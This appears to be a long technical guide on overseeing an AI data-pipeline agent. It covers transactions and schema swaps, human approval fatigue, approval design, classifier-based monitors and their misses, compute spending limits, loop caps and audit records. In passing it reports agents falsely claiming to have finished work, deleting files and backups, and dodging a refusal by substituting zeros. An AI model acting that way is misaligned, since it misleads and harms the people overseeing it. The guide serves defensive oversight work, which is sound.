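Sheng and colleagues wrote that neither Snowflake, a large data warehouse vendor, nor Databricks offered a ready-made way to run a pipeline as one transaction. Databricks has since added part of this. Its *Transactions* describes a block of SQL statements that either all take effect or all roll back, across as many as 100 tables. An example in Databricks' *Transaction modes* includes a small verifier. The example loads a day's sales into a staging table, raises an error if there are none, and otherwise merges them into production.

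These transactions cannot create, alter or drop tables, though. dbt commonly rebuilds a table with a create statement, so the retailer would have to rewrite its job. A reviewer also cannot see the changes from another session before the commit, and a transaction that waits for a manual commit rolls back after ten minutes of inactivity, so an engineer who is asleep could not approve it in time. A rollback leaves no failed branch to inspect. Databricks does keep the lineage events, which record what the transaction read and wrote, so an auditor may later find records of writes that never took effect.

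Snowflake offers less protection here because each statement that creates a table commits by itself and also commits any transaction that was already open, according to Snowflake's *Transactions*. Putting "begin" and "commit" around a typical dbt run would therefore not make it a single transaction. If one insert in a transaction fails, a script that doesn't handle the error can also still commit the others.

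The usual substitute is to copy, test and swap. A script first clones the production schema. Snowflake's *Clone dynamic tables* describes clones that share the source's data, so the script doesn't have to copy it. On Databricks, a shallow clone copies only a table's metadata, while a deep clone copies the data too. When the agent proposes a change, a continuous-integration job (which automatically tests each proposed change) builds the new tables in the clone, which serves as a staging schema. The verifier runs there and a person reviews the result. A deployment job then swaps the clone with the production schema. Snowflake's *ALTER SCHEMA* describes a swap command that effectively renames both schemas in a single operation. If the pipeline spans several schemas, Snowflake's *ALTER DATABASE* describes the same swap for whole databases.

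The swap publishes everything at once, but it replaces the production schema instead of merging the two versions. A clone is independent of its source, as Snowflake's *CREATE &lt;object&gt; … CLONE* explains, so it lacks anything other jobs write to production after the cloning. If the retailer swaps the schemas at nine in the morning, those writes disappear from the tables people read. The retailer has to either pause the other jobs during the repair or replay their writes.

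Cloning affects more than the tables, and Snowflake's *Cloning considerations* lists many of these effects. Scheduled tasks in a clone start suspended. Cloned streams, which track table changes for later steps to process, lose access to unprocessed records. Cloned pipes, which load new files automatically, can load the same data twice into the original table if their definitions use that table's full name. The cloned schema does not inherit permissions granted on the original schema itself, and the swap also exchanges permissions, so someone should use a trial copy to check that the finance department can still open `finance_report` after the swap.

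Table history also has a gap, because a clone's history begins when the clone is created. The retailer should keep the swapped-out schema for a while, since it holds the older versions and allows a quick swap back. The agent should not have access to the deployment job's account, which can replace every production table in a second.

### How carefully people approve

In all of these arrangements, a person gives the final approval. Most of the evidence on how people handle approvals comes from coding agents, whose approval prompts are much like those a data agent would produce.

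Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

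Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it compared with these testers. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a real production system may well do better. These facts don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, as those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%).

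In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported and come from samples that don't represent all developers, and practitioners may be less careful than they say.

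*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents harming people's files and links 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In its opening example, one guard asks a person for approval five times, and another asks about hundreds of actions, all routine except one that is malicious. The second guard provides more oversight but a worse result, because the reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit by the time the malicious action comes up.

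However, cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants reviewed each action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants who set them blocked roughly 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

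The reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so this is hardly evidence against approval fatigue, but it suggests that "ask" is a poor setting for something nobody should approve. If the retailer knows that its agent must never delete table history, it should set the rule to refuse such requests automatically.

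Data branches reduce the number of prompts without this problem, because most of the agent's writes no longer affect anyone. Only publication needs a decision. A reasonable division for the retailer would be:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read permitted tables, or write to a branch or scratch schema | No approval |
| Merge the code and publish the new tables | One approval for both |
| Rewrite past days' figures, or delete production rows or tables | Approval, after a fresh backup |
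| Change a contract, the verifier or the job's schedule | Separate approval |
| Send messages or data outside the company | Approval of the exact content and recipient |
| Change its own permissions, or delete backups or table history | Refuse |

Some evidence supports asking users to approve a whole repair instead of each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were surely unappealing rather than dangerous, but people still seem to read a plan and think about it.

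The agent should also stop when it doesn't know what the engineer wants. In Wu and colleagues' study, 57% of developers wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. If the agent stops overnight, a question such as "Should a total of '£40' become 40?" is better for the engineer to find in the morning than a request for permission to run a script.

### What the approver has to see

An approval prompt that reads "retry job 4417" gives a person almost nothing to judge, because it shows the command but not its effect on the tables, which matters far more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

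Suppose the retailer's agent has chosen the bad repair. A useful request would contain the following, with invented figures:

| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Code difference | One changed line in `orders_clean`, which converts `order_total` to a number and leaves it blank if that fails |
| Row counts | 48,210 raw orders and 48,210 rows in `orders_clean`; 3,120 blank totals, compared with 0 the day before |
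| Affected tables | `orders_clean`, `revenue_daily`, `finance_report` |
| Cost estimate | About the same as one normal nightly run |
| Way back | Previous versions available for seven days |

A hurried reviewer might see that the row counts match and miss the 3,120 blanks that reveal the mistake, so the request should put any figure that has changed sharply near the top. The list of affected tables should come from the pipeline's graph, because an engineer who approves a change to `orders_clean` may not remember everything built from it. The request should also say how to undo the change, because Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer.

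A program should collect these figures from the branch and the platform instead of relying on the agent's summary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The survey also gives modest support for showing code differences, since developers who inspect them were less likely to approve changes to databases and production settings without careful review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely to both inspect the differences and review such changes.

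### Tying an approval to exact arguments

An approval is reliable only to the extent that what runs matches what the person saw. Someone who approves "run the nightly job" hasn't reviewed what will run if a branch override makes the job use code from a different branch. The same problem arises if the agent adds another commit to a git branch after it has been approved.

The approval should record the tool, every argument, the exact version of the code, the version of the data on the branch, and the target. Just before execution, the program that enforces approvals compares the call with this record and refuses it if anything differs. Yan mentions Conleash, a system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. An approval to publish to production is safer if it can be used only once.

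Approvals also need to expire because data can change even when the code doesn't. The engineer's figures come from last night's orders. If the agent uses the approval two nights later, there may be 9,000 blanks instead of 3,120, or the checkout team may have changed the column back. An hour or two is probably long enough for a merge that is ready. If production changes within that time, the approval should expire early and the verifier should run again.

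Users left to choose for themselves tend to grant broad, standing approvals. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is practically the same as letting it run anything. Salerno and colleagues warn software designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also want systems to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to publish data with blank values might replace the blanks with zeros and ask again.

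### Automatic checks and samples

Automatic checks don't get tired as human reviewers do. Claude Code's auto mode passes each tool call to a classifier, a model that blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

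Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a UK safety company, in a separate test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

For a data pipeline, the verifier probably matters more than such a classifier. A call that retries a job looks harmless to a model that reads only the call, but any damage appears in the totals. A classifier is better at detecting when an agent asked to repair a price column tries to export the customer table. Isolation helps in both cases, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring.

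Once automatic checks let routine changes through, people can examine a sample of them afterwards. If the retailer's engineer inspects a random 10% of the agent's nightly changes, the chance of catching a single bad change is one in ten. If the agent repeats a mistake every night, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, within ten nights and about 96% within thirty. These figures assume that the engineer recognises the mistake. Sampling therefore suits small, recurring errors that the retailer can correct later, but it is a poor defence against a deleted table.

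The retailer could also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally send its own approvers a faulty request, prepared on a branch that cannot be merged. If they approve most of these requests, the retailer will learn that its reviews often miss faults, which the approval log alone would not show.

### Undoing a change

Restoring an earlier version from table history is the quickest way to undo a bad merge. Bauplan can return production to an earlier commit, and Snowflake keeps old versions of tables for a set period. That period is at most one day on Snowflake's Standard Edition, while Enterprise customers can choose up to 90 days. If an agent publishes bad data on Friday night and nobody notices until Monday, a Standard customer can no longer restore the good version from table history.

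Restoring only `revenue_daily` would create another mixture of old and new data, so the retailer has to return all three tables to the same moment. Snowflake can clone a whole schema as it was at a past time. The clone fails if any table's history has expired, unless the administrator chooses to skip those tables, which produces an incomplete copy. Restoring into a separate schema first is also better, because production will have received good orders since Friday, and returning it directly to the old version would delete them along with the blanks.

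History does not replace a backup, because an account that can cut the retention period to zero can remove the ability to restore earlier data. PocketOS lost its volume backups because they were stored on the volume that the agent deleted. The retailer needs a backup in a separate account, with credentials that are not stored anywhere on the agent's machine, and it should practise restoring from that backup.

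Discarding a branch cannot undo effects outside the tables. For example, if a transformation emails every customer whose order has a blank total, even a trial run may send those emails, and they cannot be recalled. Bauplan prevents this by blocking transformation code from the internet. On a platform that allows internet access, the retailer can have the pipeline write the emails to a table and a separate job send them after the merge.

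Data exports are hard to reverse because no one can be sure of recovering every copy. Anthropic graded the harm in agents' sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible local action, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 meant irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code.

A wrong figure can leave the system in the same way. Once the finance director has quoted Friday's revenue to the bank, restoring `revenue_daily` corrects the table but not the figure the bank received. The retailer then has to find out who opened `finance_report` over the weekend and send them the right number.

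## Limiting compute and spending

Discarding a data branch removes its tables, but the retailer still pays for the queries that built them. A spending limit therefore helps only if it takes effect early enough, and many limits on data platforms take effect hours late.

### Two bills

An agent runs up costs for its own model usage, which providers usually charge for by the token (a short piece of text), and for the compute used by the queries and jobs it starts. Different companies often bill for the two, so a team can easily limit one and forget the other.

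*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of both model usage and queries. It tested 14 models on 210 tasks in the simulated warehouse of a food delivery company, which has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Over 9,869 runs, the models cost $14,502 and the queries $6,160. The queries' share of the total depended heavily on the model, at 15% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 92% for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Somebody who chose Luna because its model usage costs $0.06 a task would pay about $0.70 a task with queries included.

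A Snowflake warehouse is a compute cluster that uses credits, the company's billing unit, for as long as it runs. A resource monitor can suspend warehouses that reach a credit quota, but Snowflake's *Working with resource monitors* warns that these monitors don't cover AI services. An agent that only sends SQL can still run up AI charges, because Snowflake's SQL includes functions that call a language model. A query that uses one to classify the delivery note on each of the retailer's 48,210 orders may make 48,210 model calls. The monitor would count only the warehouse time, although customers also pay for the model calls, as Snowflake's *AI cost management and governance* explains.

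Snowflake's budgets do cover AI services, but they can also miss usage. *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes a budget for one agent built on Snowflake's agent service. If someone uses that agent through CoWork, Snowflake's AI assistant, Snowflake charges the usage to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent doesn't count it. If the retailer's agent calls an outside model provider directly, none of these controls count its tokens, and the limit on model usage has to be set with the provider or in the host.

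### Limits that act before a query runs

Stopping a bad query before it starts avoids its entire cost. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has the clearest limits of this kind because its on-demand pricing charges for the amount of data each query reads. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a dry run, which checks a query and returns the number of bytes it would read. A tool server can do a dry run of every query the agent writes and return the estimate, so that the agent can narrow the query before running it.

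A dry run doesn't block a query, but BigQuery's "maximum bytes billed" setting can. If the estimated bytes exceed the maximum, the query fails without a charge. On clustered tables, which keep related rows together, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may reject a query that would have stayed under the maximum. A bigger problem is that an agent that writes its own query requests can leave the setting out, because it is part of each request. The tool server should add it, and the agent shouldn't have credentials that let it bypass the server.

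A `LIMIT` clause doesn't make a query cheaper on an unclustered BigQuery table, because BigQuery reads and charges for the same data whether the query returns twenty rows or all of them. On such a table, the agent's first query in the retailer's repair, which fetches twenty values of `order_total`, would cost as much as fetching every value. The tool server could instead offer BigQuery's table preview, which shows rows at no charge.

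Snowflake charges by warehouse size and running time, and nobody knows in advance how long a query will run. The limits to set beforehand are therefore the size of the agent's warehouse and the number of queries the agent may run at once. Some databases enforce the query limit themselves. Cloudera's *User quotas in admission control* describes one that rejects a query at submission if the user already has too many running.

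### Limits that act during a run

A statement timeout stops a query that has run too long. The platform's own maximum is rarely short enough. BigQuery stops a query after six hours, but it may retry it internally after a fault such as a server restart. It can make up to three attempts of six hours each, so one query can run for 18 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*. If the retailer's queries normally finish in seconds, a ten-minute timeout leaves ample room.

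Timeouts don't help against many short queries. Ashwin_DSA, a Databricks employee answering a customer on the company's forum, could point to a statement timeout for classic SQL warehouses. He or she could not point to a documented setting that limits how often a user submits queries or one that cancels duplicates in the queue, so the tool server has to count the queries.

BigQuery also offers capacity pricing, under which customers pay for slots, its units of computing power. An administrator sets a maximum number of slots, and BigQuery never scales beyond it. This limits how fast the agent can spend. A wasteful query still runs, but more slowly. With a maximum of 100 slots, the customer pays for at most 2,400 slot-hours a day.

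A person or program can also cancel a running query. Snowflake's *Monitor and control Cortex AI Functions spending* (2026) announced ready-made code that finds and cancels expensive AI queries. This code can act only on recorded usage, which takes up to sixty minutes to appear, or about ten at best, according to Snowflake's *Managing Cortex AI Function costs with Account Usage*. An expensive query may finish before then. Cancelling a query is harmless on a data branch, but stopping a production job halfway can leave its tables inconsistent with one another.

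### Limits that act after the spending is counted

Resource monitors, budgets and most quotas add up past usage and then react. The enforcement delay is the time between usage crossing a limit and the platform acting.

A Snowflake resource monitor can stop a warehouse in two ways. "Suspend" lets running queries finish, so the warehouse keeps using credits until the last one ends. "Suspend immediate" cancels them, but the warehouse may still take some time to stop. Snowflake doesn't intend monitors for precise limits and suggests triggering suspension at 90% of the quota.

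Budgets are slower. They run on a monthly cycle, so an agent can spend a whole month's allowance in one night without exceeding the budget. When spending reaches the threshold, Snowflake runs a stored procedure, which the administrator has to write, to revoke the role that gives access to the agent. Users who also have access through another role keep it. Budgets track the agent by a tag, and a new tag can take up to eight hours to register. Google Cloud's billing budgets only send alerts.

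Snowflake's per-user quotas became generally available in August 2026, according to Snowflake's *10.29 Release Notes* (2026). They are the best of these controls for AI services, because Snowflake counts the usage and blocks the user within minutes. They are much weaker for warehouses. Snowflake's *Per-user quotas* explains that warehouse usage may not count until several hours after a query finishes, and that the automatic block applies only to AI services. One quota can't cover both because Snowflake measures them in different kinds of credit. Each limit applies per user, so a quota of 100 credits for ten users allows 1,000 credits in total.

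### How strict BigQuery's daily quotas are

A BigQuery administrator can limit how much data a project, or each user in it, reads per day, but only under on-demand pricing. Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about how strict this limit is. *Estimate and control costs* calls it "a hard cap". *Create custom query quotas* adds that BigQuery won't run an 11 TB query under a 10 TB quota, and that daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time. But *Quotas and limits* describes daily quotas as a way to guide the rate of use, and says BigQuery replenishes them at intervals through the day, typically within minutes.

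In all of these descriptions, BigQuery refuses queries once the quota runs out, which makes the quota much stronger than an alert. The descriptions conflict on when the agent can start again. If the quota resets at midnight Pacific time, an agent in London that exhausts it at 02:00 has to wait until about 08:00. If the quota refills gradually, an agent that keeps retrying may be able to query a little more data every few minutes.

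Neither version holds spending in every 24-hour period to the stated figure. An agent could use one full quota just before the reset and another just after it. If BigQuery instead refills one quota's worth over the day, the agent could start with a full quota and use the refill as it arrives. The retailer should therefore expect BigQuery to refuse queries reliably, but plan for up to twice the quota in 24 hours. (Snowflake's daily limit for CoCo, its coding agent, counts a rolling 24 hours, according to Snowflake's *Daily credit usage limits for CoCo*, which avoids the midnight problem.)

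The default quota of 200 TiB a day per project is also far too high for this purpose. Reading that much costs $1,250 at the on-demand list price of $6.25 per TiB that Tomitsuka and colleagues used for September 2026. A user can get around the quota by running the query from another project that has access to the same data, so the agent's account should have permission to run queries in only one project.

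### Calculating the overspend

The cost of a slow limit is easy to estimate:

possible overspend = spending rate × enforcement delay

Snowflake can take up to eight hours to act after an agent exceeds a standard budget, and up to two hours with a low-latency budget. An agent that uses 20 credits an hour could therefore overspend by up to 160 credits with a standard budget, or 40 with a low-latency one.

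| Control | Enforcement delay | Possible overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Standard budget | Up to 8 hours | 160 credits |
| Low-latency budget | Up to 2 hours | 40 credits |
| Per-user quota on AI services | Minutes (10 assumed here) | About 3 credits |

To keep the total within 500 credits, the administrator would have to revoke access at 340 credits under the standard budget, or at 460 under the low-latency one. No threshold can keep the total within 100 credits under the standard budget, because the possible overspend alone exceeds that limit.

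The rate in the formula should be the highest the agent can reach. Ten copies of this agent running at once could overspend by 1,600 credits. The retailer can't change Snowflake's delay much, but it can reduce the rate by giving the agent a smaller warehouse or fewer simultaneous queries. For a resource monitor set to "suspend", the delay also includes the time until the last running query finishes, so a ten-minute timeout also limits that wait to ten minutes.

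### What thirty retries cost

Suppose the retailer's agent runs a BigQuery query that reads 2 TiB. The query succeeds but returns an unexpected result, so the agent changes a condition and tries again. It runs the query thirty times in all. At $6.25 per TiB, each run costs $12.50.

| Limit | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 30 run | $375 |
| 3 TiB per query | All 30 run | $375 |
| 1 TiB per query | BigQuery refuses all 30 | $0 |
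| 20 GiB per query, and the agent narrows every attempt to fit | All 30 run | At most $3.66 |
| 10 TiB per day, with no refill during the run | 5 run, BigQuery refuses 25 | $62.50 |

A per-query cap stops an expensive query only if the cap is set below what that query would use, and it doesn't limit how many queries an agent runs. Tomitsuka and colleagues capped each query at 20 GiB but didn't limit the number of queries. Their most expensive run, by the model Muse Spark 1.3, cost $11.36 on BigQuery, which would take more than 90 queries even if each one reached the cap. The retailer needs one cap on each query and another on the total across queries.

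### How many queries agents make

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become the largest users of databases, because agents explore with many quick queries where a person would write a few careful ones. They had GPT-4o-mini make 50 separate attempts at each question in BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL, and broke the resulting queries into their component operations. Often fewer than 10–20% of the components were distinct. In slides for a later talk, *Towards Agent-First Data Systems*, the group put the redundant share of small components at over 85%.

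Because this overlap is between independent attempts at the same question, it is good evidence of what parallel agents would waste but weak evidence that a single agent repeats itself. For single agents, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 averaged 12.67 SQL queries per attempt on 22 tasks that each combined two databases. The average fell to 10.38 when the prompt included hints, such as which column held the relevant information. A short description of the retailer's tables may therefore save more than a clever limit would, though this evidence comes from a model that is now old.

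The agent's design matters at least as much. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compared four systems on 50 questions. Two of them, including the paper's own, needed a median of 4 database executions per question, and the other two needed 18 and 20. The systems that needed more executions query the tables to test guesses about them, or develop several candidate answers in parallel.

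More queries don't reliably produce better answers. In Tomitsuka and colleagues' test, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 model calls per task and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82, yet Opus solved more than twice as many tasks. Tasks where Muse scored below 5 out of 100 accounted for 57% of its BigQuery spending. Muse's queries cost $11.77 per fully solved task, compared with $2.37 for Opus.

Some of the waste comes from loops. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines a loop as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row, which a program can check. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples. *DeLoop* (2026) studied agents whose history a program keeps summarising to save space, which makes it easier to lose the record of what they have tried. With the small model Qwen3-8B, runs that contained loops took 10.5 more actions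 on average than runs without. Looping runs also failed more often. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of them failed, compared with 12% of the others. Hard tasks may cause both the looping and the failures, so breaking a loop won't necessarily make the task succeed, but it does stop the wasted spending.

A cache, which stores results for reuse, can prevent some of the repetition. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, removed 35.2% of redundant search calls this way. For the retailer, a cache suits table descriptions better than query results, because an agent that repairs `orders_clean` and then checks it using a cached query result will see the old fault.

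### When a limit causes an outage

The agent and the nightly job might share a Snowflake warehouse that a resource monitor suspends at a monthly quota. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the quota at 01:30 on the ninth of the month, the monitor suspends the warehouse as designed, and the 02:00 job can't start. The warehouse stays suspended until the next interval begins, which by default is the first of the following month, unless an administrator raises the limit or detaches the warehouse from the monitor. If `finance_report` uses the same warehouse, the finance department can't open the old figures during that time either.

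A separate warehouse for the agent prevents this only if that warehouse has its own monitor, because warehouses under one monitor share a quota. A monitor on the whole account can still suspend every warehouse, including those with almost no spending. It is safer to have the account monitor only send notifications, or to set its suspension threshold far above normal use.

BigQuery has the same problem with projects. When a project's quota runs out, BigQuery stops for everyone in it. A per-user quota doesn't fully solve this, because the same limit applies to each person and service account in the project, and a limit low enough for the agent may be too low for the nightly job. The agent should have its own project. A separate project also protects production from congestion, because all queries in an on-demand project share about 2,000 slots and a queue of 1,000 interactive queries. A busy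 agent in the same project could slow the nightly job without reaching any spending limit.

A team that shares an agent can also lose access because of other teams' spending. In an example from Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets*, the finance department loses access when the agent reaches its overall budget, even though the department hasn't used up its own.

When an agent with separate compute reruns the nightly job, the job still runs on production compute, and its cost counts against production's limits. Starting the job uses almost none of the agent's own budget, but the rerun can be the most expensive thing the agent does all night. The only way to limit this spending is to count how often the agent starts the job and cap that number.

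### Caps on steps, retries and jobs

Most software for building agents already has a step limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing reliably stops, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned. Seventeen of the loops were retries without a limit. In an assistant published by Nvidia, when the model returned an empty reply, the program added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no maximum number of retries. The scanner covers only faults visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that keeps trying new queries without making progress.

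Hou and colleagues also found limits in the wrong place. A cap on the turns within one agent call doesn't stop an outer loop from calling the agent repeatedly. The retailer could build such a loop without noticing. If a failed job starts an agent that applies a fix and reruns the job, each new failure starts another agent with its step counter at zero. The cycle can continue until morning even though every agent stays within its limit. The counter for job starts should therefore cover the whole night, and it belongs in the tool that starts the job, where a new session can't reset it.

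Retries in different layers multiply. If the agent tries a call three times, the tool server tries each of those three times, and the orchestrator does the same, one failing step can run 27 times. It is better to let one layer retry and switch off retries in the others. (Repeating a write can also duplicate data, however little it costs.)

Stopping an agent at its third identical call is a reasonable rule, with an exception for status checks, because an agent waiting for a job needs to check the same run repeatedly. The rule also misses an agent that changes one character each time, so the total number of calls still needs a cap. A reminder can come before the hard stop. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent that runs DNA-sequencing pipelines with an open model, a reminder to stop and summarise ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two continued until they reached the cap.

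A step cap that is too low will interrupt good repairs. Tomitsuka and colleagues allowed 500 model turns, and only 56 of their 9,869 runs reached that number. Two models accounted for all 56. The retailer could record a few dozen successful repairs and set its cap at about twice the number of steps in the longest one. When the agent reaches a limit, the host should save the agent's findings for the engineer, and a person should decide whether to raise the limit.

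### Limits for the retailer's agent

The settings below assume BigQuery with on-demand pricing, a separate project for the agent, and a model from an outside provider. The figures are judgements about what suits a business of this size.

| Limit | Setting | Enforced by | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | $5 a night | Host, with a monthly cap at the provider | Lower it to $0.05 and start an ordinary repair |
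| Steps | 100 per task | Host | Replace the model with a script that never finishes |
| Identical calls | Reminder at 3 in a row, stop at 5, status checks exempt | Host | Have the script repeat one lookup |
| Data read by one query | 20 GiB | BigQuery, through a setting the tool server adds | Query a larger table and expect an error without a charge |
| Running time of one query | 10 minutes | BigQuery, through a timeout the tool server sets and follows with a cancellation | Run a deliberately slow query |
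| Simultaneous queries | 2 | Tool server | Send five at once |
| Data read in a day | 1 TiB | BigQuery quota on the agent's project | Lower the quota, use it up, and confirm that the nightly job still runs |
| Starts of the nightly job | 2 a night | The tool that starts the job | Call it three times from two different sessions |
| Running time of the nightly job | Twice its usual time | Orchestrator | Run a dummy job that only waits |
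| Monthly total | Alerts at 50% and 80% of the expected bill | Billing budgets for both costs | Set a very low budget and see who gets the email |

With these limits, the worst night should cost about $17.50 plus two runs of the nightly job. The $17.50 covers $5 for the model and $12.50 for queries if BigQuery allows twice the daily quota. On Snowflake, a small warehouse with its own monitor would replace the two limits on data read. The monitor should reset daily and suspend the warehouse immediately at 90% of its credit quota.

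The tester should use the agent's account and look for the refusal in the platform history as well as on the screen. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot quota and limit errors* includes a query for recent quota errors, but it searches only for the reasons `rateLimitExceeded` and `quotaExceeded`. Google Cloud reports a breached custom daily quota as `usageQuotaExceeded`, so the tester should add that reason to the query. For limits that act late, the tester should record when the agent crossed the limit and when the platform stopped it, and use the delay in the overspend formula. Testing a standard Snowflake budget can take eight hours, so it is best to start in the morning.

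## Recording what the agent did

A repair leaves records in several systems even if nobody plans for it. The engineer can usually make sense of them the next morning, but an auditor eight months later may find that some have expired and that nothing connects the rest.

### Debugging logs and audit records

A debugging log helps a developer find out why a program failed. The developer chooses what to log, often as free text, and a missing entry rarely matters much. An audit record is for someone who wasn't present and may not trust the people involved.

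Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sets four requirements for an audit record, none of which is met by labelling a stream of log entries "compliance". The record must have a fixed structure, the system must produce one for every decision, any later change must be detectable, and an auditor with only some of the records must still be able to put bounds on what happened.

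In Tallam's architecture, one component decides whether an action may go ahead, and controls on the network, identity, endpoint and data enforce the decision. The deciding component first writes a provisional record of the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and the identifiers of related records. Each control then adds a signed statement of whether it did its part. If the outcome stays blank, an auditor can see that an action was authorised but nobody reported how it ended. The retailer can copy this with little effort by having the tool server write an entry before it sends a call, and refuse to send the call if the write fails.

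Such records, which Tallam calls complete by construction, are complete only for actions that pass through the deciding component. They would not have included the PocketOS deletion, for example, unless the network controls had forced the request through that component.

The evidence on partial records is also hard to interpret. Tallam defines a reconstruction as a range of possible behaviour that narrows as the auditor obtains more records, yet reports that the range never narrowed in 1,000 synthetic workflows. The definition and the result are consistent only if the extra records made no difference. The practical advice is still good that each record should make sense by itself and identify related records, so that an auditor can tell when one is missing.

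### Four sources and what each one misses

The agent's trace is the host's step-by-step record of a task. It includes the engineer's request and the model's stated reasons, but it records what the agent asked the platform to do, which may differ from what the platform did. If a call times out, the trace may show a failure even though the query finished and wrote its rows. Tracing software also tends to send its data in the background, so the last few steps can be missing from the trace if the program crashes.

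The tool server's log shows which tools the agent called and with what arguments. For example, Boomi's MCP Gateway records the tool, the server behind it, the arguments and an optional tag for the agent. If nobody sets the tag, two agents may look the same in the log. The log also doesn't record calls that bypass the server, or anything a stored job does after the agent starts it.

Platform history covers those cases, but it usually doesn't show who made the request or why. It also omits calls that the tool server refused, because they never reach the warehouse.

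Data lineage records which tables fed which. An engineer can use it to trace a wrong total in `finance_report` back through `revenue_daily` to `orders_clean`. Lineage doesn't show whether the values were right, and on its own it rarely shows who started the run.

### Joining the sources

A trace identifier is a value attached to every step of one task. The host creates it when the engineer makes the request and sends it with each call, commonly in the `traceparent` web header. The tool server copies it into the query's metadata, as a query tag on Snowflake or a job label on BigQuery. An auditor can search each system for the same value and put the results in order.

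The tool server should set the tag, because an agent that controls its own database session could leave it out or change it. Even then, the identifier only helps to find records and doesn't prove who made them. When an application sends its own trace data to Databricks, the application chooses the trace identifier, but Databricks attributes the data to the owner of the access token and ignores any other identity named in it.

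The identifier is often lost when the agent starts a stored job. The agent's request includes it, but dbt then starts a new run under the job's own service identity and labels the queries with the job's tags. A search for the identifier will find the agent's lookup of twenty `order_total` values and its request to start the job, but none of the statements that rewrote `finance_report`. Those statements are the most important part of the record, and the search results don't show that they are missing.

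The tool that starts a dbt job can link the agent's trace to the queries the job runs. dbt's API takes a free-text cause with each start, so the tool can put the trace identifier there and save the run number that dbt returns. The job's configuration can add the same run number to the tag of every query. An auditor can then use the trace identifier to find the run number, and the run number to find the queries. A later retry may have a new run number, which the tool also has to save. Without these links, an auditor has to match records by account and time, which becomes guesswork if two runs overlap.

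Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that traces can contain every call without showing which calls ran under a particular delegation. If the engineer approves a repair and later asks the same agent to tidy up some old tables, both tasks may share a trace. Each approval therefore needs its own identifier.

### OpenTelemetry and OpenLineage

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how a request moves through several programs. It represents each step as a span, which has a start time, an end time and usually a parent span. It now has naming conventions for generative AI, so a tool call's name and arguments can have the same labels in different products.

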